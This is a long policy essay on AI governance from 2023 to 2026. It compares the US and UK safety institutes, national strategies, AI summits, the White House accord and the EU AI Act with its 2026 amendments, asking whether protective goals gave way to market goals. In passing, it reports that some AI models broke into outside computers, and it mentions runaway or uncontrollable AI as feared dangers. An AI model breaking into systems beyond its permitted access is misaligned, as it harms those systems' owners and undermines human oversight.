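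Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to a set of American organisations without giving it to the British testers. The journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time within a month that the company had not submitted a model to them. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

The administration withdrew the request a few weeks later. American developers could again give the institute models before release, according to a newspaper report of 11 October summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). A government that mainly wanted to attract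 AI companies probably would not have planned such a call.

The American request has no obvious commercial motive, since British tests cost the companies little and a good result might reassure foreign customers. Earlier in 2026 the US government had gone much further and put security ahead of sales. It stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which cut the company off from paying customers abroad.

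### Markets, security or political control

People cannot guard themselves against an engineered virus or an attack on the power grid, so preventing these is a protective goal, and a turn to national security is not goal drift as defined here. The goal is narrower than the founders' and can also cause harm. For example, a government that learns a model can break into computers may want to use that ability before it warns anybody. But a security agency will accept lost sales to prevent an attack, unlike an agency that has turned to the market.

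Closer political control can accompany either protection or market building. A president can use it to make tests stricter out of worry about AI, or to suppress the results out of worry about share prices. The six signs can help to tell which is happening.

| Sign | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | Understanding risks, though ministers talk more about growth | Moved clearly towards the market in 2025 |
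| Ministry in charge | Moved closer to the prime minister | Still Commerce on paper, with growing White House control |
| Who must prove what | Unchanged: companies need not prove a model safe to the institute | Unchanged: testing is voluntary |
| Client | Governments | Industry by its mandate, increasingly the White House in practice |
| Money and output | Large budget, continued publication | Small and flat budget, little recent publication |
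| Conflict cases | Kept testing for dangers and pressed for access | Chose security over foreign sales; hid test results for disputed reasons |

The turn to security best explains how the British institute changed. Ministers removed bias from its remit and added crime, but they kept the tests for dangerous capabilities and paid for them generously. The government's talk of economic growth in 2025 is weak evidence of a drift toward market building, since Kyle (2025) also told Parliament that none of the promised prosperity was possible "unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents". The institute's protective work has survived a change of governing party and a change of prime minister.

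The American case is more mixed. The 2025 mandate is the clearest move towards the market in either country, and it came from a secretary who said he wanted to free innovators from limits. But the administration's actions in 2026 fit security and political control better than market building. It arranged to see more models and restricted exports that companies wanted. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. The new mandate has lasted only eighteen months, under one president, so it is too early to call the change goal drift.

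The halt to publication fits all the explanations. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning what a model can do, spares companies embarrassment, and lets the White House decide what the public hears. A security motive would be more believable if the administration gave Congress the results in confidence, or at least published a list of the models it had tested and the faults that companies had fixed. The centre did something like this with ChatGPT Agent. Without such a list, the centre could find a model dangerous, the White House could let the company sell it anyway, and nobody outside would know there had been a conflict.

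## How have government AI strategies and AI summits changed since 2023?

The safety institutes are small parts of much larger AI policies. By 2025 the American and British governments and the European Commission had published strategies that devoted more space to growth than their earlier documents did. But the earlier documents had market goals too, and a British one included such a goal in its title.

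### Three pairs of documents

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), set out eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure". The second is already about the market, since Biden expected innovation and competition to "allow the United States to lead in AI". Four more mainly concern protecting workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

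The order also required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies did not need permission to release a model, and no model known in 2023 had reached the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as companies were beginning to reach that threshold.

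Six months later his administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan called for faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. Agencies were to look for rules that hindered AI and consider giving less money to states with strict AI laws. Past orders of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, were to be reviewed for undue burdens on AI innovation.

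In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews in bulk. Consumer protection conflicted with market building in this case, and the FTC chose market building. Consumers may have lost little protection, because two of the FTC's five commissioners had objected in 2024 that the order lacked evidence of harm.

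The plan also has protective parts. Officials promised research on why AI models behave as they do and how to control them, and tests for national security risks. They also wanted to require laboratories with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen their customers, and to enforce this, whereas Biden's officials had relied on the laboratories' word. By a rough count, eight of the thirty policy headings in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policies, mainly concern preventing harm, compared with five of Biden's eight principles. Headings and principles are different kinds of things, so these numbers are only suggestive. It is clearer that security remained while protections for consumers and against discrimination mostly dropped out, as they did from the American institute's mandate.

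British policy changed less than its reputation suggests. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said she wanted Britain to be "the best place in the world to build, test and use AI". She warned that people would not adopt AI unless they trusted it, which repeats the argument that protection builds markets by making consumers confident. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and redress, at first without any new law. Parliament might later require them to have "due regard" to the principles. Britain's financial regulator once had the same weak kind of duty to consider competitiveness, but here the duty would be to consider protection.

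In January 2025 the UK's Labour government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford. One of his principles was to "be on the side of innovators". He proposed increasing public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster. Regulators would have to report every year on AI innovation. Clifford suggested a new central body with legal powers and a "higher risk tolerance" if they fell short, according to *The UK's AI moment*, an analysis by the trade association techUK. Like the approval times that financial regulators publish, such reports could draw staff away from protective work.

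The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* described a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". This is accurate if we start from late 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety, or from July 2024, when Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to Bird & Bird's *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan"*. It is much less accurate if we start from March 2023, because British ministers talked mainly about growth both before and after a period of about a year when they were unusually worried about AI.

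The stated aims of the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 were to promote the use of AI and to address its risks. The Commission proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk uses, which led to the AI Act, and wanted Europe to attract more than €20 billion a year in AI investment. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mostly about investment. In it, the Commission sought up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and aimed to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the Commission's ambition to become "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence" as one sign of a worldwide race. But the AI Act was already law when the plan was published, so the Commission may have written less about protection because it thought that work was done.

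### From safety to impact

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, each with a different emphasis.

| Summit | Title | Who endorsed the main declaration | Main joint promise by companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Let governments test new models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU | Set limits on risk and hold back models that exceed them |
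| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | No new safety promise |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Share data on how people use AI, and test models in more languages |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments began with AI's "enormous global opportunities" but also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Seoul declaration listed safety alongside other goals, calling for AI that was "safe, innovative and inclusive". Yet companies made their strongest promise in Seoul, where sixteen of them agreed to define risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below those limits. Each company chose its own limits and faced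 no penalty for ignoring them, but about a dozen had published such safety policies by the Paris summit.

Discussion at the Paris summit was largely about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Commission wanted to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" in its early days. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement for different reasons. British officials objected partly because it didn't adequately address national security, so their refusal doesn't show that they had lost interest in risk.

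At the New Delhi summit, India's government treated AI mainly as a way to develop poorer countries, through better access to computing power and tools in local languages. This interest in development may explain the summits' new emphasis better than industry pressure does. The host chooses the topics, and most of the governments that joined after Bletchley have no leading AI company to restrain. They have more reason to worry that their citizens will get the technology late. Some of the safety work also moved from the summits to the network of institutes and to an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

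The titles are therefore weak evidence of goal drift, and the companies' promises are somewhat better evidence. A company can lose billions by withholding a dangerous model, but sharing usage data costs it very little. The New Delhi summit did not cancel the Seoul promises, but it gave companies no new reason to keep them. None of the four declarations legally binds a government or a company.

### The argument from the race

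People who want fewer rules for AI usually appeal to competition between countries. They expect advanced AI to determine which countries are rich and militarily strong, and they think somebody will build it whatever any single government does. They argue that because rules slow developers down, a country that regulates heavily will fall behind one that does not. The American plan also says that whoever has the largest AI industry "will set global AI standards". On this view, people who care about safety should want their own country to win, because otherwise a less careful rival will write the rules.

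Clifford adapted this argument for a country that cannot expect to win. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", so that it had some influence over the values and safety of future systems. He called this an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from better computers and training, and if it continued, Britain would have a share in the decisions. In the UK government's official response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed that "this race is speeding up". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the American case in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, and OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

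Clifford had a point about influence, since a country with its own leading developers would not have had to wait for Washington before testing new models, as Britain briefly did in September 2026. But while the race argument appeals to military strength, most of the measures that governments derive from it, such as faster permits, more exports and fewer rules, serve market goals. A minister who would hesitate to weaken a safety rule for company profits may find it easier to do so for national security.

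Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether deregulation would help them. He thinks it would help only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three.

The first claim is that speed gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The American plan partly concedes this, because officials expected the risks in American models to preview what adversaries would have "in the near future". However, test scores may understate the gap on hard tasks, and companies keep their best models private for a while. Supporters of the race can also argue that a lead of a few months would be enough if AI begins to speed up its own development. Whether Abiri is right depends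 mostly on whether a slight lead will at some point decide the outcome.

The second assumption is that rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The example is weak because both companies also benefited from large subsidies. He also cites better evidence, a review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. However, an AI developer may lose more from a month's delay than a cement plant would.

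*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument from aviation. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the risk is now about 1 in 29 million. Better engines and navigation account for some of the improvement, so the figures do not show how much the rules achieved. Aviation is also a favourable example for the argument, because crashes kill customers and make the news, unlike many of the harms people fear from AI.

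The third assumption is that a country without safeguards will be more secure. Abiri expects it to be less secure, facing propaganda and hacking in the near future, then biological weapons that are easier to make, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. This is his strongest reply, because most of these dangers, such as an engineered virus, would also harm the country that wins the race.

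But his first and third replies are hard to combine into a case for strict rules in one country. If dangerous abilities spread within months, American rules will delay them by only months, and careless developers abroad can undo the precautions taken in California. The delay would still be useful if governments used it to improve DNA screening and computer security. However, the faster AI spreads, the more protection depends on agreements between countries, or at least between the few companies that reach each new ability first.

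### From a draft order to an accord

The Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models in spring 2026, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a comment from the think tank CSIS. Trump abandoned a draft order in May and signed a softer one on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, Associated Press, 2026). The White House begins *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but it also asks developers to give the government early access to models that could be used in cyberattacks.

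The length of that access was a minor point of conflict between the government and some people in the industry. The May draft allowed up to 90 days before a company shared a model with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The government moved about four-fifths of the way from its first draft to the industry's number. A 30-day wait uses up about an eighth of an eight-month lead over China, a modest delay for a chance to repair hospital computers before attackers get the same tool. Companies can also refuse, as the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

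By September several AI companies had admitted serious safety failures, some involving models that broke into outside computers. On 29 September Trump met the industry's leaders, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned no government reviewers when he explained how this would work: companies will have internal controls and risk reviews, outside auditors will check them, and boards of directors will review the auditors' reports.

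Trump called the accord "morally binding", implying that it is not legally binding. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also call the commitments voluntary in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The FTC might bring a case against a company that deceived its customers by publicly claiming to follow the accord when it did not, but the agency has orders to avoid burdening AI innovation.

The stated reasons for the accord combine protection with market building. *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that companies wanted to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the meeting that safety is "how trust is earned". Officials at the first American safety institute had made almost the same argument. The companies may have been more honest in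 making it, since they had just lost some trust and had a commercial reason to win it back. That reason will weaken if the public forgets the incidents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Voluntary promises have been followed by a binding requirement before. Seven companies made such promises to Biden in July 2023, and his order with its reporting duty came three months later. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. But Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

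Securities law had already required Anthropic to tell investors about the risks, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Basu, Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No comparable federal law entitles people who don't buy shares to be told, though they face the same risks.

In early October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to put the accord into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry found a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American finance has such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. It has power because federal law requires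 nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the SEC supervises it. Clayton knows this arrangement well from chairing the SEC between 2017 and 2020. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave the new organisation as soon as a rule became expensive, so the main thing to watch is whether Congress makes membership compulsory.

It is unclear from Trump's own statements how far he wants to go. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". At least in public, he takes the danger more seriously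 than he did in September, but he has consistently resisted binding rules. Of these American measures, his task force's October demand that developers report security incidents comes closest to imposing a duty, if the task force can enforce it.

### Talks, a call and a request

The race argument assumes that China will not slow down, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to test that assumption. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had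 also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

None of this binds either country. An incident channel can still be useful, because a government is less likely to retaliate if it learns quickly that an attack came from a runaway program and not from the other government. Guardrails are harder, because each side would have to believe that the other was keeping its promise, and neither has said how it would let the other check.

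On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Since the Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, a company can probably keep this promise without changing much. In one respect it is weaker than the Seoul promises of 2024, which required companies to set their own limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Still, the French government put safety back in the title only twenty-one months after France hosted the summit that turned from safety towards investment, which suggests that the shift towards the market may not last.

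António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the most ambitious proposal. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November he called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He cannot compel them. Governments could turn such a framework into a treaty, which would bind the countries that ratified it, but treaties on much less valuable technologies have usually taken longer than a year. He made the request four days after Trump rejected robust regulation, and a framework without the United States would not cover most of the companies that build the strongest models.

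## Is the EU AI Act a protective law or a market law?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds companies, unlike the summit declarations and the White House accord. A company that breaks one of its bans can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But EU lawmakers based most of the Act on their power to legislate for the internal market, and they modelled it on European product safety law.

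### From risk classes to a CE mark

The Act's duties depend on how much harm a use of AI could do. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, building face recognition databases from images scraped from the internet, and reading people's emotions at work or school. High-risk uses are legal under strict conditions. They include safety components of products such as surgical robots, and stand-alone systems in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. For chatbots and artificial images, companies mainly have to disclose that AI is involved. Most other AI systems, such as spam filters, carry no such duties.

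For high-risk systems, lawmakers borrowed the methods they use to regulate toys and lifts. Suppose a firm in Lyon wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. It has to assess the risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records, make sure a person can overrule the software, and test its accuracy and security. It then declares that the software meets the requirements, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and lifts, and enters the software in a public database. After that it can sell in all 27 member states.

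The Act sets out these requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical detail. Firms don't have to follow the standards, but if they do, the authorities presume they comply with the law. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones such as face recognition may need approval from an outside body, so the Lyon firm can check its own compliance. The burden of proof still protects applicants, because the seller must be able to show compliance before the first sale, but it will protect them less if nobody reads the firm's file until something goes wrong.

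Product safety methods also suit some harms better than others. A laboratory can measure how hot a heater's surface gets. It is much harder to set a limit on how many more women than men a hiring program can wrongly reject, and the choice is partly political. Under this system, engineers in a private standards body may end up making that choice.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of such models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. They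 do not need a CE mark or anyone's permission to release the models.

### Article 1 and what came before it

According to *Article 1*, the European Commission's online copy of the purpose clause, the Act aims "to improve the functioning of the internal market" and to spread the use of trustworthy AI, "while ensuring a high level of protection" for people's health, safety and basic rights. The clause ends with support for innovation. Protection comes after the word "while", as it does in the 2023 product safety law, whereas REACH puts it first.

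The European Commission had ranked the goals in much the same way when it proposed the law in April 2021. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* called the proper functioning of the internal market the "primary objective". Some member states were considering their own AI rules, and the Commission feared that companies would face a different law in each country. Two of the proposal's four specific objectives were protective (safe systems that respect fundamental rights, and better enforcement of existing law) and two were about the market (legal certainty for investors, and a single market for trustworthy AI). The Commission also wanted to give people "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions", which applies the earlier idea of the confident consumer to AI.

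The Commission stated the purpose of its proposal in the first recital, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces, rather than in a purpose clause. It named the internal market as the purpose, and protection as one of several "overriding reasons of public interest" that the law also pursued. A drafting table from the Council of the European Union (2021) shows that the draft Article 1 only listed what the law contained. In the final text, lawmakers moved the purpose into Article 1, where it carries more legal weight. They also added democracy, the rule of law and the environment to the things to protect, and uptake and innovation to the market goals.

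The Act's operative provisions changed more than its purpose, mostly towards protection. The Commission proposed four bans, and the final Act contained eight. Parliament and the governments also added the chapter on general-purpose models. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some companies now have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. People can complain to an authority, and they can demand an explanation of some decisions based on such a system.

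The Act's legal basis still causes difficulties. Lawmakers relied on the treaty article on personal data for the rules on police use of face recognition, and on the internal market power for the rest. Since the Tobacco Advertising case, a law based on the internal market power has to improve the conditions for trade, and it is hard to see how banning cities from giving residents a social score does that. The legal basis also limits what national governments may do on their own. Under a recital in the 2021 proposal, member states may not restrict how companies develop, sell or use AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it, and the final version keeps this rule. This comes close to full harmonisation, so a country that wanted to ban emotion recognition in shops, for example, might be unable to. The Act does let countries protect workers more strongly and restrict police face recognition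 further.

### Does trust serve the public or the brand?

Some scholars saw the Act as market making before lawmakers had finished it. For *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, Krarup and Horst (2023) collected all of the roughly 1,500 official EU documents from 1977 to 2021 that mentioned AI. They counted the documents and mapped which subject keywords appeared together, to see which policy fields AI had reached. They then read 27 important documents from 2015 to 2021 closely for tensions and contradictions in how officials described the problem.

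Krarup and Horst concluded that the single market was a "fundamental but overlooked engine" of EU rules on AI. In the EU's policy documents, officials treat removing trade barriers and protecting rights as compatible, and often as helping each other. Krarup and Horst argue that ethics and markets are "deeply entangled" in EU policy, so it makes little sense to ask which one officials really meant. They do not dismiss the ethical language as a pretext.

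Their material shows convincingly that market reasoning appears throughout the documents, but the Commission would have had to write this way whatever its aims, because it needed a market reason to legislate. The documents also end in 2021, before Parliament and the national governments added most of their protections. And two goals that are inseparable in policy papers can still conflict later, when a deadline arrives and companies aren't ready.

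Paul (2024), in *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, used documents and expert interviews to examine why the Commission was so attracted to sorting AI by risk. She argues that the Commission used risk analysis to impose order on a confusing new field and to build a common European market in it. By outlawing a few uses and tightly controlling others, at least in its public statements, the Commission could present trustworthy AI to the world as a European trademark. Paul thinks the usual explanations, that risk classes are a rational way to solve problems or that they make a regulator look legitimate, don't fully explain the Commission's choice.

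If she is right, the market goal gave the Commission a reason to be strict, much as Chicago's packers needed inspectors who really rejected diseased pigs. But while importers could find out if pork made people ill, a bank that buys credit-scoring software can't easily tell whether the European version treats its customers more fairly. The trademark could therefore keep its value for some time after enforcement became lax.

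In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU lawmakers had treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". They reviewed earlier research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and found that trust depends on much more than risk. A person may distrust welfare software that meets every standard because she distrusts the welfare office, or trust a chatbot that doesn't deserve it. They therefore doubted that the EU could engineer trust through a law like this, and warned that people's trust might not match how trustworthy the systems are. If a CE mark made people trust software too much, it would help to sell the software but weaken their protection by making them less careful.

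Other writers see the Act chiefly as a law about rights. The Italian law professor Nicoletta Rangone, in *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* in The Regulatory Review, calls the EU's model "rights-driven", in contrast to a market-driven American model and a state-driven Chinese one. In her reading, the EU wants to protect fundamental rights and shift some power from large technology companies to users and smaller firms. In one of her examples, schools in the EU may use software that adapts lessons to a pupil's results, under the strict rules for high-risk systems, but not software that infers pupils' emotions. That ban has blocked educational experiments that other countries have tried.

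The bans are good evidence for her reading. A ban on software that reads pupils' emotions closes the market for it rather than making it easier to trade. One can reply, with Paul, that a few bans improve the reputation of everything that remains legal. But a government that mainly wanted a good reputation could have gained one without also regulating eight long lists of uses in areas such as hiring, credit, schools and policing. The Act that lawmakers adopted in 2024 was a strongly protective law that used the tools and the justification of market law.

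### The liability rules that never came

In its 2021 memorandum, the Commission expected rules on liability to complement the Act. It proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Someone suing over harm from an AI system normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult if only the defendant knows how the system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had influenced what the system did.

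The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It made the announcement in the week of the Paris summit, where JD Vance attacked European regulation, so many people suspected American pressure. But the proposal had already been stuck for some time, and several governments had never liked it.

The withdrawal took away no existing right, and people with physical injuries still gained from the directive on liability for defective products that the EU adopted in 2024. It covers software, makes some facts easier to prove, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. But victims can use it mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data. If the Lyon firm's software unfairly rejects a job applicant, she can't claim under this directive, though the withdrawn one might have helped her.

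### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report on competitiveness that dense regulation could deter investment, and companies complained that they could not prepare for duties whose details did not exist yet. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states' governments approved it on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin.

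The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) promise to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection". The main changes are these:

| | AI Act of 2024 | After the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
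| Staff knowledge of AI | Ensure a sufficient level | Support its development, with no guaranteed level |
| Systems in sensitive areas that the firm judges not to be high-risk | Register them and summarise the reasons | Register them without the summary |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Matching rules under machinery law by August 2028 |
| Intimate images of real people without consent, and child abuse images | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |

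Lawmakers also reduced paperwork for small and medium-sized firms and extended some of this relief to slightly larger ones. They narrowed what counts as a safety component, so software that only shortens the wait for a lift, for example, no longer risks being classed as high-risk unless its failure would endanger people. Where another product law already gives equal protection, as may be the case for medical devices or toys, the Commission can set aside the overlapping duties in the AI Act. These changes probably do the public little harm, provided the Commission judges honestly whether the protection is equal.

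The shorter registration form is a clearer loss. Firms may decide for themselves that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk if it does only minor preparatory work. Rangone gives the example of software that picks out suspicious taxpayers for an inspector to examine. Under the 2024 rules, the firm had to publish a short summary of its reasons, which a journalist or campaigner could have challenged. Now it only has to name the exemption it relies on. It must still write down its full reasoning, but only the authorities can demand to see it. The Commission had wanted to abolish this registration.

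In the other direction, the Omnibus gave the AI Office, a department of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large platforms and search engines. The office's officials can enter business premises, copy records and order access to a system. They can fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. Central supervision also makes it harder for a company to benefit from a lenient national authority. This is a real concern because Rangone reports that the authorities in Italy, Spain and Ireland are under government influence. But lawmakers promised the office only "adequate" resources, without giving a figure.

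The new ban on "nudifier" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such images if their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. Lawmakers based the whole Omnibus on the internal market power alone, but they were still able to add this new protection, which they justify in the recitals mainly by the harm to women and children. The ban is weaker evidence of how they rank their goals, because hardly any respectable company wanted to defend the apps, although developers of general image generators do have to pay for better safeguards.

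Lawmakers also gave existing AI generators of images, sound and text until 2 December to mark their output as artificial. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked for a longer delay.

Critics disagree about whether the changes went too far or not far enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and had hoped for a proper revision, but in her view the EU only gave itself more time. By contrast, in November 2025 more than a hundred organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, condemned the Commission's wider digital plans, which would also change data protection law, as a historic rollback of people's rights. Rangone objected that the Commission was rewriting central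 provisions months before they applied, through a fast procedure without a full public consultation or an impact assessment.

She also criticised the proposal to let more companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The final version allows this only where strictly necessary, forbids companies from passing the data on, and requires them to delete it afterwards. Whether these limits are enough depends on enforcement. But using such data can also protect people, because it is hard for a firm to discover that its software disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it.

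Raposo's complaint is useful evidence against goal drift, because she wanted the duties weakened and found them mostly intact. Her view also conflicts less with the campaigners' than it seems to, because she is judging the rules that will apply in 2028, while they are worried partly about what happens to people before then.

### Sixteen months without the rules

The postponement is the most important change, and it at first appears to be a simple conflict between companies that wanted more time and people affected by high-risk systems who needed the rules. Lawmakers gave companies sixteen more months for stand-alone systems and twelve more for those inside products.

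But the standards really were late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Many governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the law. If the duties had begun on time, the Lyon firm would have had to guess how much testing was enough, and some countries might have had nobody to check its answer. Applicants would have gained some protection, but much less than the law was meant to provide.

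Lawmakers who put protection first might therefore have postponed the duties too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they would have done so in six cases out of ten, and that lawmakers who put the market first would have done so in nine. The postponement then multiplies the odds of drift by only 1.5.

The way lawmakers postponed the duties is more revealing, because they delayed whole sections of the Act, including duties that need no technical standard. For example, the Act requires employers who use high-risk software to help choose staff to tell the applicants, which they could do by e-mail. Lawmakers could have let this duty start in August 2026 and delayed only the technical ones. Data protection law gives applicants some similar rights, but mainly when software makes the decision without any real human involvement.

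The duties for general-purpose models also took effect without standards, in August 2025. The Commission hasn't asked for standards on them. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead, and since August 2026 it can enforce the duties with fines. So lawmakers kept to the timetable for the models that worry the AI safety institutes most. Comparing these models with high-risk systems isn't entirely fair, because only a few companies develop the models, while thousands of firms, many of them small, may sell or use high-risk systems. Still, the Commission could have tried harder to give those firms interim guidance, and the Act let it write its own common specifications if the standards bodies failed to deliver.

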